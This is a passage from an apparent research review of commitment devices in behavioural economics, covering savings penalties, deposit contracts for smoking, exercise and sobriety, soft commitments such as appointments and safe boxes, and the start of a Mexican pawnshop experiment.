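One example of her model is a saver who earns 1,000 pesos on each of two paydays and wants something that costs 1,500 pesos but is worth 1,600 to them. To afford it, they must save 500 pesos on the first payday. On each payday, there is a 30% chance of an emergency that takes that day's entire income. If this happens on the first payday, they can't save, but they still owe the penalty.

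The smallest penalty that will make them save, in pesos, is

D = 500 − β(0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 600) = 500 − 570β

The first 500 is what they give up on the first payday, and the bracket is what they can expect in return on the second. If there is an emergency, they spend the 500 on other things. Otherwise they buy the item, which leaves them 600 pesos better off than if they had only that day's income to spend. Present bias shrinks this return but not the immediate sacrifice, and the penalty has to make up the difference.

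Suppose the saver's β is 0.5, so the penalty has to be at least 215 pesos. A sophisticated saver knows this, and also knows they have a 30% chance of losing the 215 pesos to an emergency, which is an expected cost of about 65 pesos. The plan succeeds only if there is no emergency on either payday, which has a 49% chance, and success leaves them 100 pesos better off. The expected benefit is 49 pesos, less than the expected cost, so they refuse the account.

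Now suppose the saver has the same β but believes it will be 0.7. They think a penalty of 101 pesos will be enough to make them save, which lowers the expected cost to about 30 pesos, so they accept. On the first payday, the penalty turns out to be too small, and they spend their income and pay it, like the partially naive worker who signed up for too small a fine.

In this model, people who correctly predict their own self-control choose the smallest penalty that will keep them saving, so people who overestimate it even slightly choose a penalty that is too small and default. People naive enough to expect to save without help refuse the account, so those most at risk are the ones who know they have a problem but underestimate it.

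Raising the minimum penalty would help partially naive people if the new minimum was high enough to make them save or to deter them from signing up. If it was still too low to do either, they would default anyway and lose more.

To test the model, John needed to know how aware people were of their present bias. Before offering the accounts, she asked them to imagine winning ten restaurant meals to use over two years. They said how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. She treated a larger gap between the two answers as a sign of greater awareness. She identified people with present bias separately, from their choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones.

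Among people who showed present bias, those who reported more temptation were less likely to accept the instalment account, as the model predicts. Those who did accept tended to choose larger penalties. People who reported more temptation were also less likely to accept the account and then default.

This evidence is only suggestive. The payment choices identified only 17% of participants as present-biased, including about 14 of the 63 defaulters. John thinks this test probably missed many present-biased people, since over a third of participants always chose the earlier payment. Her measure of awareness also combines choices about money with answers about meals, and money and meals may not tempt people equally.

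### Was it just bad luck?

The defaulters may have made a sensible choice in signing up and then been unlucky. Someone whose child falls ill may be right to stop saving, and a contract can be worth signing even if it sometimes ends in default.

John tested this explanation by looking at when clients defaulted. If emergencies are equally likely each week, a similar share of the remaining savers should default each week. Instead, 35 of the 114 clients (31%) paid nothing after the opening deposit. Another eight made one more payment and stopped. Only ten of the 63 defaulters had made more than five payments.

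In a later survey, 45% of participants reported at least one emergency, such as illness, job loss or flood damage, over about six months. That is about a 3% chance per week, far too low to explain why 31% stopped immediately.

Differences in how prone people are to emergencies don't seem to explain why defaults were concentrated at the start. The most prone clients would drop out first, but to produce the pattern John observed, a large share of clients would have had to have emergencies at a rate well above 0.31 a week. The highest rate any client reported was 0.12. People with a history of frequent emergencies were also no less likely to accept the account, although they would be expected to avoid it.

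The tropical storm that hit Mindanao in early December 2012 can't explain most of the defaults, because 41 of the 63 defaulters had already lost their accounts by then.

Bad luck still explains some of the failures, though it can't explain most of the early ones. Clients who reported more emergencies were somewhat more likely to default, and serious illness or death of an earner was a particular risk.

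Even with bad luck ruled out, clients may have defaulted because they misjudged something other than their own present bias. Participants who accepted the instalment account had overestimated their future income more than those who refused, although defaulters had not overestimated it more than clients who succeeded. Women with little say over household spending were more likely to default, perhaps because they had not expected arguments about setting money aside every week. John's timing evidence is therefore stronger support for the claim that many clients signed up by mistake than for the claim that they underestimated their present bias.

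Clients' later choices also suggest that many had made a mistake. When marketers offered them another round, 71% of the defaulters declined, compared with 35% of those who completed their plan. Among people with present bias, those who reported little temptation were the least likely to want the account again, so some of the naive clients may have learned from the experience.

### Do savers prefer a stricter lock?

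John's clients mostly chose the weakest penalty they could, but savers don't always avoid strict terms. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?*, asked people to divide money between an account with free access and a commitment account. They randomly assigned each person's commitment account a 10% penalty for early withdrawal, a 20% penalty, or a ban on early withdrawals. In the design that Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2012) presented, the accounts ran for a year at 22% interest, and savers chose when the restriction would end.

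When both accounts paid the same interest, people put more money into the commitment account if its terms were stricter. According to *Self Control and Commitment*, an earlier version of the study by Beshears, Choi and colleagues, the account that allowed no early withdrawals attracted the most money. The researchers show that people who know they have present bias would behave this way, even if they were unsure how much money they would need later.

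When the commitment account paid more interest than the other account, stricter terms made less difference. Beshears and colleagues take this as a sign that some participants were naive or had no present bias. Such people have little use for a lock but may accept one to earn higher interest. The size of the penalty hardly matters to them if they don't expect to withdraw early. A higher penalty did not reduce the amount people committed in any of the versions.

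The risk here is different from the risk in the penalty contracts that people often avoid, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Savers can avoid an early-withdrawal penalty by leaving their money alone, which is easy unless they need it urgently, whereas John's clients had to find another 150 pesos every week to avoid theirs. Participants in the experiment by Beshears and colleagues were also dividing money that was already available, so the results show how people choose to protect savings, not whether a lock makes them save more later.

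### Getting money into the account

*Commitments to Save* (2021), a review by the poverty research centre J-PAL, covers 21 savings products from 12 randomised trials in Africa and Asia, including both Philippine experiments. The products range from locked accounts to regular visits from deposit collectors. More than 20% of the people offered each product accepted it, and many products increased bank savings. But people who opened an account did not always use it.

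High take-up does not always mean that people want a lock. In one Kenyan trial, 87% of small-business owners who had no bank account opened one that was free to open but had high withdrawal fees. J-PAL notes that they may have accepted the fees to have a secure place for their money. When researchers in another Kenyan trial encouraged parents to open a mobile bank account, more parents opened an ordinary account than a locked one.

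One way to deal with missing deposits is to send money to the account before the saver can spend it. Brune, Giné, Goldberg and Yang tested this with tobacco farmers in Malawi, who could have part of their crop proceeds paid directly into an account locked until a date they chose. The farmers also had access to an ordinary account. Once farmers had signed up, they no longer needed the willpower to make a deposit after the harvest. John lists this trial among those in which commitment accounts increased farmers' use of inputs such as fertiliser.

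However, few farmers wanted the arrangement. J-PAL reports that 21% signed up and John reports 5.5%, so they may have counted different stages of the process. J-PAL notes that people are less willing to accept an account that both restricts withdrawals and requires deposits, and cites John's instalment account, which had 27% take-up, as another example.

Direct payment also works only for people whose income passes through a bank or a buyer who can divert some of it. A trial in Ghana used salaries that workers already received electronically. The Green Bank offered its SEED clients automatic transfers from their ordinary accounts, but few had their income paid into a bank, and only two of the 202 signed up.

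## Do contracts that put people's own money at stake hold?

In a deposit contract, people stake their own money on reaching a goal, such as giving up smoking, and lose it if they fail. The instalment account that John tested worked partly this way. Researchers have tried similar contracts for smoking, exercise, drinking, clinic visits and office work. Most people refused them, and many who signed lost money, but several of the contracts still changed behaviour.

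### A deposit against smoking

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) reported the results of CARES, the Philippine smoking trial, in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. They worked with the Green Bank of Caraga, which had also offered the SEED account. The bank's marketers approached 2,000 smokers in the street and offered the contract to 781 of them, chosen at random. Another 603 received cards with pictures of blackened lungs and other effects of smoking, and the remaining 616 were the control group.

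The contract worked as follows:

1. The smoker opened an account with at least 50 pesos (about $1). It paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals.
2. For six months, a bank employee visited most clients every week to collect more deposits. Marketers suggested paying in whatever the client would have spent on cigarettes.
3. Clients who then passed a urine test for nicotine got all their money back. If they failed or missed the test, the bank gave it all to charity.

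Only 83 people (11%) signed the contract. The share was 12% when the bank offered to collect deposits and 4% when clients had to bring them to a branch. The average client ended up staking about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

Sixty-six percent of the clients failed the six-month test and lost their savings. They had staked an average of 277 pesos, compared with 1,080 pesos for those who passed. A larger stake may have helped people quit, but people who were already managing to quit also had more reason to keep paying in. Nine in ten clients opened the account with the minimum deposit, so abandoning the attempt in the first days would have cost them about $1.

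The bank arranged the six-month test up to four weeks ahead, and a smoker could pass it by not smoking for a few days. So Giné and colleagues relied mainly on the second test, at 12 months, which came with only a day or two's notice. Everyone received the same 30 pesos for taking it. Smokers offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, an increase of about a third. The lower figure counts everyone who did not take the test as a smoker.

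This gain is probably not due to the deposits alone. If it came entirely from people who signed, signing would have had to raise their chance of quitting by about 31 percentage points. But only 21 of the 83 signers (25%) passed the 12-month test, and some of them would have quit anyway. In the largest wave of the trial, people who refused the contract also did slightly better than the control group. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer itself may have prompted some people to try to quit, but these differences could be due to chance, as could the gap between the contract group and the picture-card group.

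The weekly visits may also have helped clients quit. Clients might not have wanted to smell of smoke when the collector arrived, and the trial can't separate this pressure from the fear of losing money.

Three clients who passed the six-month test gave interviews about three years after the offer. Two were still not smoking, and both thought they would have quit eventually without the contract. The third had started again soon after the first year. She said fear of losing her savings had helped her resist, but this incentive disappeared when the contract ended.

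Two of the researchers also had ties to the commitment website stickK. Karlan was its president, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.

### Deposits against rewards

CARES compared a deposit contract with almost no help. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) compared deposits with rewards among 2,538 smokers across the United States who worked for the pharmacy company CVS Caremark or were relatives or friends of its employees.

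One group received only the usual help, such as advice and, for some, free nicotine replacement. Smokers offered the individual reward could earn $800 for staying off cigarettes for six months, with payments after 14 days, 30 days and six months. Those offered the individual deposit had to put down $150 of their own money. If they quit, they got that money back plus $650 in rewards. Two other schemes used similar sums but tied each person's payment to the results of a group of six. Researchers used saliva or urine tests to determine who had quit.

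| | Usual help | Rewards | Deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the scheme | – | 90.0% | 13.7% |
| Quit for six months, among everyone assigned to the scheme | 6.0% | 15.7% | 10.2% |
| Quit for six months, among those who accepted | – | 17.1% | 52.3% |

The deposit and reward groups in the last row contain different kinds of people, which may explain part of the threefold difference in favor of deposits. Someone willing to stake $150 on quitting is probably more determined than the average smoker and might do well under any scheme.

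Halpern and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen to the same people under each scheme. They assumed that everyone who would accept a deposit would also accept a reward, and adjusted for how much more likely these people were to quit anyway. For this 13.7% of smokers, they estimated that deposits raised the quit rate by 13.2 percentage points more than rewards did, with a wide confidence interval of 3.1 to 22.8 points. The advantage would be smaller, and could be zero, if these people were more determined to quit than the researchers estimated.

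Suppose an employer offers each scheme to 1,000 smokers. About 60 would quit with the usual help.

- About 137 accept the deposit scheme. It raises their quit rate by about 31 percentage points, which produces 42 extra quitters.
- About 900 accept the reward scheme. It raises their quit rate by only about 11 points, but this produces 96 extra quitters.

The deposit contract helps the people who sign it more than the rewards do, but so few sign that a smaller share of everyone offered it quits. It would match the rewards if about 31% of people signed instead of 13.7%, and if the additional signers benefited as much as the first ones. They might not, since people who need more persuading to sign may also find it harder to quit.

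The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted by The Pharmaceutical Journal, wanted to know whether a smaller deposit could attract more people without making the scheme less effective. He thought rewards were the better choice if nobody could find a way to get people to enrol.

At 12 months, six months after the payments ended, about half of those who had quit could no longer prove they were not smoking. By this measure, only the reward schemes still beat usual care. The true relapse rate may have been lower, because fewer people sent in samples by then.

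### A pledge after the payments stop

Rewards often stop working when the payments end, so a deposit contract might be more useful as a follow-up to a reward program. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012) tested this in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise* with 1,000 employees of a large American company that had its own gym.

For four weeks, the researchers paid employees in the treatment group $10 per gym visit, up to three times a week. They then invited about half of this group to stake money on a pledge to keep going for another eight weeks. To keep the pledge, employees only had to avoid going more than 14 days without a visit. If they broke it, their stake went to charity. The other half received a nearly identical message that encouraged the same goal but didn't mention staking money, so any difference between the two halves should come from the chance to stake money,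 not from the encouragement.

Of the 346 employees invited to stake money, 12% did so. They staked $58 on average, and 63% of them kept their pledge. Many could fund the stake from the gym payments they were still owed, which may have felt less painful than using their savings.

In the two months after the payments ended, employees who had received only the payments were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to visit the gym in a given week. The difference was 9 points for employees who were also offered a pledge. Over the rest of the year, the payments alone had no clear lasting effect overall, but attendance in the group offered the pledge was still about 25% higher than in the control group. In the published version of the study, Royer and colleagues report that this effect was detectable several years later.

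The offer therefore had a substantial effect even though only 12% of people signed. To raise the whole group's weekly attendance by 6 percentage points, those who signed would have to become about 50 points more likely to attend each week. That is plausible, because someone who would otherwise never go has to attend about every second week to keep the pledge.

However, employees who already exercised often were at least as likely to make a pledge as those who didn't, so the 63% who kept it include people who would have exercised anyway. Among employees who exercised less than they wanted to, those who were optimistic about reaching their target seemed somewhat more likely to make a pledge, which again suggests partial naivety.

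### Paying to stay sober

In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) found much stronger demand for commitment among 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. The drivers came to a study office each evening for three weeks and took a breathalyser test. Under the sobriety contract, a driver received 60 rupees for coming and another 60 if he was sober. Drivers typically earned about 300 rupees a day.

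After three days on this contract, one group of drivers could keep it or take a flat payment instead. About half preferred the contract to a flat 120 rupees, although the contract could never pay more than that. About a third preferred it to a flat 150 rupees, giving up 30 rupees on each day they came sober and 90 on each day they did not.

Schilbach suggests several reasons for the high take-up. Most drivers had been drinking for years and knew how it harmed them. They had also tried the contract before choosing it, and were giving up study payments they hadn't yet received rather than money they had already earned. Trying the contract does seem to have mattered, since by the end, drivers who had been on it throughout were about 14 percentage points more likely to choose it over the higher flat payments than drivers who had never tried it.

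Drivers assigned to the contract were about 13 percentage points more likely to arrive sober than drivers in the control group, and the effect was about the same among those who could choose. But the second result is weak evidence about contracts that cost drivers money, because the choice Schilbach carried out nine times out of ten was between the contract and a flat 90 rupees, and a driver who expected to be sober at least half the time could gain by choosing the contract.

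Most drivers who responded to the contract drank later in the day instead of drinking less. They had about one drink fewer before the visit, but their total daily drinking fell by only about 0.3 drinks, which could be due to chance. Drivers on the contract still saved over 50% more at the study office than the control group. A locked savings account also increased saving, but combining it with the sobriety contract did not increase saving further. This suggests that being sober when deciding whether to save partly substituted for a locked account.

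### Paying in advance for a clinic visit

In *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020) tested an apparently easier goal. They studied about 1,700 people in rural Punjab who had high blood pressure or were at high risk of it. Doctors held weekly village clinics, and the researchers recommended three visits over six months. A visit normally cost 30 rupees, about an hour's wage.

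Under the contracts, people had to pay for these visits in advance. Some contracts required more than the normal fee and returned part of the money at each visit. Others let people choose how much to prepay, and most chose less than the fixed contracts required.

About 14% of people bought a contract at full price. Halving the price raised take-up to 26% for the fixed contract and 39% for the one with a payment they chose themselves. But 62% to 77% of buyers, depending on the contract, never went to the clinic.

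The contracts had no detectable effect on attendance. Without a discount, 8.9% of the control group made at least one visit, compared with 9.5% of those offered the fixed contract and 9.9% of those who could set their own payment. Of the people offered a contract with a discount, 13.7% made at least one visit, slightly fewer than the 14.5% of those offered the discount alone. The researchers also found no improvement in blood pressure or weight.

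Bai and colleagues estimate that participants had an average β of 0.365 but believed it was about 0.795, which suggests that many were partially naive. They calculate that, to offset the others' losses, each visit would have to be worth about 115 rupees to the people who went. In their model, slightly larger required payments would have increased these losses.

### Targets at work

Data-entry workers in India did better with one-day contracts. *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports a 13-month experiment in which workers could set themselves a target on randomly chosen days. Workers who met their target received their usual rate for each accurate entry, and those who missed it received half, so setting a target could lower a worker's rate but never raise it. The usual rate was 0.03 rupees per entry, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace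 Productivity in India*.

Workers chose a target 36% of the time. The researchers estimate that having a target raised the output of workers who chose one by 6%, the same gain that an 18% increase in the pay rate would have produced. Since workers usually declined, offering the choice raised output by only about 2% on average.

The benefits were larger for workers who seemed more present-biased. Kaur and colleagues identified these workers by how much harder they worked as payday approached. Offering them a target raised their output by 9% on average. After two months, they were 20 percentage points more likely to choose a target than workers whose effort changed less. A mistake cost a worker only part of one day's pay, whereas a CARES client could lose six months of savings.

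### Which contracts did people keep?

| Contract | Stake | Take-up | Follow-through, or nearest measure | Average effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking, Philippines | About 550 pesos on average | 11% | 34% passed at six months | 3.4 to 5.7 points more passed at 12 months |
| Quitting smoking, United States | $150, plus a possible $650 reward | 13.7% | 52% quit for six months | About 4 points more quit than with usual help |
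| Gym pledge, United States | $58 on average | 12% | 63% kept the pledge | About 6 points more likely to attend each week |
| Sobriety, India | 30 to 90 rupees a day in lost study pay | About a third | Sober on about half of days, among all those offered a choice | 13 points more likely to arrive sober, but little change in total drinking |
| Clinic visits, India | Fees paid in advance | 14%, or 26% to 39% with a discount | 23% to 38% went at least once | No detectable effect on visits |
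| Work targets, India | Half of the day's piece-rate pay | 36% | Output 6% higher among those who accepted | Output about 2% higher |

The people, countries and goals in the table differ too much for it to show what makes a contract work, but it is evidence against some simple explanations.

People don't always keep a contract just because its target is easy. Going to the gym once a fortnight is easier than giving up cigarettes, and more people managed it. But a clinic visit every two months looks easier still, and most people who bought a contract to do that never went. Many of those who signed the gym pledge already had a routine to keep up, because they had first been paid to go for four weeks. The clinic contracts were for people with high blood pressure, who often have no symptoms to remind them to see a doctor.

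The size of the stake matters in theory, but these trials provide little direct evidence of its effect. In both the Philippine smoking trial and the Punjab clinics, people who could choose their own stake tended to start small. Halpern's trial suggests that a large stake also deters people from signing up, since most smokers would not risk $150 even for the chance of a $650 reward.

The immediate loss from giving in may matter more than the total stake. A driver who drank before his evening visit lost 60 rupees that day. A CARES participant who smoked in the second month might lose nothing until the test in the sixth, and could still hope to quit before then. In Punjab, people had already paid, so staying home cost them nothing more that day. They gave up the visit and any refund, but present bias makes it easy to believe that one will go next time.

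Automatic enforcement can't explain the differences, because in all six contracts a bank, employer or research team held the money from the start. This avoids the problem with Schelling's bets between friends, but it only ensures that people lose the money if they fail.

All six contracts also required independent proof of success, usually a test result or an electronic record. But people only had to provide that proof. The rickshaw drivers could drink after the breathalyser test, and CARES clients could plan around the date of their urine test. Employees at the company gym could have logged in and left without exercising, although staff and research assistants saw no sign of this. They could also have moved their workouts from another gym, but Royer and colleagues estimate that at least 70% of the extra visits during the paid weeks were new exercise.

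## How do soft commitments compare with hard ones?

Most people refuse deposit contracts, and many of those who sign lose their money. A soft commitment puts no money at risk, so more people might accept one, but it may also be easier to break. Four randomized experiments have compared looser devices with stricter ones. The looser device did better in three and worse in the fourth.

### Pledges, boxes and locks

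The hard commitment did better in a six-month online experiment reported in Burke, Luoto and Perez-Arce's *Soft versus Hard Commitments* (2014). The researchers gave money to Americans who had trouble saving, and the participants could take it after a short delay or save it. *Burke, Luoto and Perez-Arce (2014) on Soft and Hard Commitments* (2015), a blog summary of the experiment, gives the sum as $50, $100 or $500 (usually $50) and the interest rate as 30% a year. Participants decided how much of each possible sum to save before they knew which one they would get.

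The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three accounts:

- The ordinary account allowed withdrawals at any time.
- The soft account had the same terms, but participants first thought about their savings goals and how it would feel to reach them, and then pledged to work towards them.
- The restricted account allowed no withdrawals for six months.

On the first day, people with the soft account saved the most. Almost all of the difference came from impatient people, identified by questions about time preferences. Patient people saved the same amount whichever account they had. According to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Do You Promise?*, an article about the experiment, impatient people who made the pledge saved about as much as patient people.

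Six months later, the soft accounts held more money than the ordinary ones. The restricted accounts held the most, because people had gradually withdrawn money from the soft ones.

However, the experiment's design favored the restricted account. Participants were dividing money they had just been promised, and savings earned a very high interest rate, so most were willing to put some money even in the restricted account. In the Philippine experiments, most people turned down a locked account, and many who accepted one never made another deposit. Burke and colleagues also compared balances when the restriction ended, before people with restricted accounts could spend their savings.

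In Kenya, Dupas and Robinson (2013), in *Why Don't the Poor Save More?*, looked at whether people bought what they were saving for. They worked with 113 savings clubs, whose members pay into a shared pot and take turns to receive it. The researchers encouraged all the clubs to save for health products, such as mosquito nets, and asked members about their savings goals. They then offered each club one of four devices, or none:

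- a safe box, which was a metal box with a padlock and key
- a locked box, which was the same except that a programme officer kept the key and would open the box at the shop once the member had saved enough
- a health pot, which was an extra shared pot that bought a health product for each member in turn
- a health account, in which the club's treasurer kept each member's savings for medical costs.

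| | Using it after 12 months | Extra spending on preventive health products, in shillings | Change in share reaching their health goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe box | 71% | 169 | +14 points |
| Locked box | 66% | 58 | −3 points |
| Health pot | 72% | 331 | +13 points |
| Health account | 97% | 18 | +4 points |

Members of clubs without a device spent an average of 258 shillings (about $3.40), and 34% reached their goal. The effects shown in the table for the locked box and the health account could be due to chance. But the health account was meant for emergencies, and it seems to have helped with those. In the control group, 31% had recently been unable to afford medical treatment, and the account lowered that share by about 12 percentage points.

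Dupas and Robinson think the locked box did worse than the safe box because money locked away for a mosquito net could not pay for a doctor. The gap in spending between the two boxes could be due to chance, but the gap in reaching goals probably isn't. Users did not seem to dislike the lock. When the researchers offered them the key after six months, 75% asked the officer to keep it, although some may have done so only because it was the existing arrangement.

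The locked box did help people who gave money to friends and relatives without getting help in return. It raised their health spending by about 250 to 280 shillings, perhaps because it gave them a reason to refuse requests. The officers could not have stopped users from spending the money on something else, but only 6% of users thought this was allowed.

Neither box helped the 16% of participants classified as present-biased. The health pot may have helped them, but the estimate is too uncertain to tell. The result for the boxes seems to conflict with the online experiment, where the pledge helped impatient people most. However, impatient people are not necessarily present-biased, since they may dislike a wait just as much when it starts far in the future. The online savers also had to resist temptation only once to make their deposit, whereas the Kenyans had to keep adding money for months.

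### Cash or vouchers

*Loose knots* (Karlan and Linden, 2025) tested two versions of a savings programme for Ugandan pupils in the last three years of primary school. In both, pupils paid money into a box at school and could not take it out until the end of term. The programme team then set up a small market at the school. In 39 schools, pupils received their savings as vouchers, which they had to spend at the market on school supplies or services, such as practice exams. In another 39, they received their savings in cash and could spend it on anything. A further 58 schools did not have the programme.

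Pupils saved much more when they expected cash. In the second year, savings averaged about 2,900 to 3,600 shillings (just over $1) in the cash schools and 1,300 to 1,500 shillings in the voucher schools.

Higher savings did not improve learning on their own. Half of the schools in each version also held a meeting for parents about supporting their children's education and using the savings programme. Test scores rose only in schools that had both cash payments and these meetings. The gain was 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about four more pupils out of 100. Pupils in these schools were also more likely to have items such as notebooks and uniforms. The meetings did not increase saving, so they probably worked by changing how families spent the money.

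Families may have disliked the vouchers because they could not use them in an emergency. They may also have worried about the prices or quality of goods at the market. Karlan and Linden think the second explanation is less likely, because the gap in savings continued into the second year, when families knew what the market was like.

The evidence on test scores is weaker once we allow for the number of outcomes the researchers tested. Pupils also reported saving less outside school, so the programme may have moved savings rather than increased them. Since both versions locked up the money for a term, the experiment compares two kinds of hard commitment. It suggests that restricting how people spend their savings can discourage them from saving, but we can't tell from it whether they would have saved as much without any lock.

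### An appointment or a deposit

In *Appointments*, Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2021) compared a financial commitment with a device that put no money at stake. They recruited 1,232 men at bars and nightclubs in Zomba, a city in Malawi where about 13% of people have HIV. HIV tests were free, and people normally went to a clinic without an appointment. Each man received 2,000 kwacha ($2.76) in phone credit for taking part, and a voucher worth another 500 kwacha if he went to a clinic.

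The researchers randomly assigned the men to a control group or to an offer of a financial commitment, an appointment, or both.

- With the financial commitment, the man received only 1,000 kwacha at first and got the other 1,000 if he went to a clinic. This stake was worth about 80% of Malawi's daily GDP per person.
- With the appointment, he chose a clinic, date and time. Clinic staff phoned two days before to remind him, and he could reschedule. He paid nothing if he missed it.

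About half of the men wanted the financial commitment. Of those who enrolled, 59% lost their stake, close to the 55% failure rate among John's instalment savers. In the control group, 11% of the men took an HIV test. Offering the financial commitment raised this rate by 8 percentage points, offering an appointment raised it by 16, and offering both raised it by 18. The financial commitment therefore added little for men who could also make an appointment.

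As with the smoking schemes, the total effect of an offer is the number of people who accept it multiplied by the average effect on each of them. Suppose a clinic makes each offer to 100 men like those in the experiment.

- About 66 accept an appointment. It raises their chance of taking a test by 24 percentage points, so the offer leads to about 16 extra tests (0.66 × 24).
- About 49 accept the financial commitment. It raises their chance by 11 to 13 points, so the offer leads to 5 or 6 extra tests.

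The second result is lower than the 8 points the researchers measured directly, probably because of chance differences among the men who did not want the commitment. The appointment does much better on either figure.

In the American smoking trial, deposits helped the people who accepted them more than rewards did, but too few people accepted. In Malawi, fewer men accepted the financial commitment than the soft one, and it did less for those who accepted. Even if all 100 men had signed up and benefited as much as those who did, it would have led to only 11 to 13 extra tests.

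Appointments did better even among men who wanted the financial commitment, so the difference isn't just because the two devices attracted different men. The researchers asked everyone whether they wanted the financial commitment before telling them whether they could have it. Among those who said yes, offering an appointment instead raised testing by almost 20 points, compared with 11 to 13 for the financial commitment. Among those who said no, an appointment raised testing by about 9 points.

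Part of the appointment's advantage arises because men with a financial commitment only had to go to a clinic to get their money back, and some left without taking a test. If we count all clinic visits, the gap between the two offers is smaller and could be due to chance. Men with appointments also received a reminder call, and those with only a financial commitment might have done better if they had received one too.

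Derksen and colleagues estimate that appointments also cost less, at $2.69 for each additional man tested, compared with $3.01 for the financial commitment if men stake their own money. The second figure would rise to $19.61 if the clinic had to supply the stakes.

### How a soft device can work

People may treat money differently once they have set it aside for a purpose. In Kenya, users of the safe box could open it whenever they liked, but they reported that keeping money there made it easier to avoid unplanned spending, including gifts to friends and relatives. Dupas and Robinson explain this by mental accounting, the economist Richard Thaler's term for treating money meant for one purpose as if it were not available for others. The control group had also been encouraged to set a goal, so having a separate place for the money seems to have mattered. Nearly 40% of the people offered a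 safe box were still using it after three years.

A reminder adds no penalty for breaking a plan, but it helps people who would otherwise forget. In Malawi, men without appointments almost stopped coming for tests about 15 days after joining the study. Men with appointments kept coming for much longer, including those who came on a different day from the one they had booked. The phone call probably reminded them of a plan they had forgotten. Derksen and colleagues cite a study in Thailand which found that reminders explained about a third of the effect of appointments on HIV testing. Dupas and Robinson cite savings research in which monthly reminders made people 3 percentage points more likely to reach their goal, compared with 14 points for the safe box that Dupas and Robinson tested.

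A third reason is that someone else may be expecting the person to act. Of the men who took a test after the reminder call, 67% came on the day of their appointment. If they had only needed reminding, their visits should have been more spread out. Derksen and colleagues suggest that the men did not want to waste the time of the staff member who was expecting them, or to have their absence noticed. Shorter waits probably don't explain the pattern, because the clinics rarely had queues. But a fixed date may also have been easier to remember or plan around.

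The Kenyan health pot applied stronger social pressure, because members had to pay in at meetings in front of the club. It raised health spending more than any other device. But it also worked as a loan, since most members received their mosquito net or other product before they had finished paying for it, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the loan from that of the social pressure.

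Social pressure also has a downside. A man who misses an appointment keeps his money but may feel ashamed. Derksen and colleagues could not measure this shame, so their finding that nobody lost money on an appointment doesn't show that missing one was harmless.

Finally, a device can make following the plan the default, so that a person has to act to abandon it. Save More Tomorrow, the American pension scheme, works this way. Employees sign up before a pay rise, so they give up nothing today and present bias gives them little reason to refuse. When the pay rise comes, their employer raises their pension contributions automatically. Their take-home pay does not fall, so they are less likely to feel a loss. To leave, they have to fill in a form, and present bias makes it tempting to put this off.

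This may help explain why most participants at one firm stayed in the plan through several pay rises. But many may have stayed because they were happy with it. Procrastination would also keep people in a plan that no longer suited them.

Research on tax refunds suggests that the way a choice is presented can matter more than a promise. In *Can pre-commitment increase savings deposits?*, Roll, Grinstein-Weiss and colleagues (2020) asked some low- and moderate-income Americans to commit to saving their refund when they began preparing their tax return. They also showed some people a version of the refund options that emphasised direct deposit into savings. Different combinations of the two raised the rate of deposits into savings accounts by 42% to 64%. Most of the increase came from the change in presentation, and the commitment had a smaller effect on average, although it worked much better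 for people who filed early.

An advance decision may be more useful if something carries it out automatically. The savings app Digit texted users to ask what share of their tax refund they wanted to save, then transferred that share for them. According to the Center for Advanced Hindsight's *Increasing savings at tax-time*, people who replied before their refund arrived chose to save 15% on average, while those asked afterwards chose 10%.

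### Why isn't a costless promise just talk?

Bryan and colleagues found no satisfactory model of why a pledge or a label should work when it changes no payoff. A model could include guilt as a penalty for breaking a promise, but that wouldn't explain why people can't cancel a promise to themselves as easily as they made it.

Dupas and Robinson later suggested an answer based on a model by the economists Kőszegi and Rabin. In this model, people compare what they get with what they expected, and falling short feels like a loss.

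Suppose a saver with a β of 0.5 has put aside 100 shillings for a mosquito net. The net will be worth 120 shillings to them next month, but present bias reduces this to 60 today. Spending the money on something else would be worth 75 today, so they spend it. Now suppose labelling the money for the net had led them to expect to buy it. Spending the money would then feel like losing the net, so the label acts like a small, immediate fine. If that loss outweighs the extra 15 shillings of value they would get from spending, they leave the money alone.

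This works only if the saver expects to keep to the plan. Someone who expects to raid the box doesn't expect to get the net anyway, so they have no net to lose by raiding it. Either expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling, which could explain why the same label works for one person and not for another. A safe box might help by making people more confident that they will reach their goal. But Kenyans who had just received a device did not set noticeably larger goals than the control group, so if their expectations changed, they probably changed later.

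Karlan and Linden point to a 2004 model of personal rules by Bénabou and Tirole, in which people judge their own willpower by their past behavior. Someone who breaks a rule today has less reason to believe they will keep it tomorrow, so they could lose all the rule's future benefits after a single lapse. This gives them a reason to resist even a temptation that would do little harm by itself.

In both models, a person can lose something by breaking a promise even when nobody imposes a penalty. But the size of that loss is hard to know in advance, whereas a deposit contract states it. The experiments don't settle how large it is either, because they mostly involved small sums or a single clinic visit. People who keep a pledge that protects $50 of savings might break it when the temptation is much larger.

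## Do binding rules help people who would not have chosen them?

Most experiments on commitment devices don't show what the device would have done for the people who refused it. The gym experiment by Carrera and colleagues was a partial exception, because some members received a contract they had said they didn't want. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a binding rule could save money for people who would have refused it.

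### The pawnshop experiment

A pawnshop customer hands over something valuable, usually gold jewellery, and borrows less than it is worth. The lender in this experiment, a large chain in Mexico City, lent 70% of the gold's value at 7% interest a month. Borrowers had 90 days to repay, plus 15 days' grace, and could pay early in any amount. They could also renew the loan by paying the interest. If they neither repaid in full nor renewed, the lender kept the jewellery and any money they had already paid.

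The experiment began in September 2012 and covered about 4,500 borrowers at six branches. Each day, a computer chose at random which of three arrangements a branch would offer:

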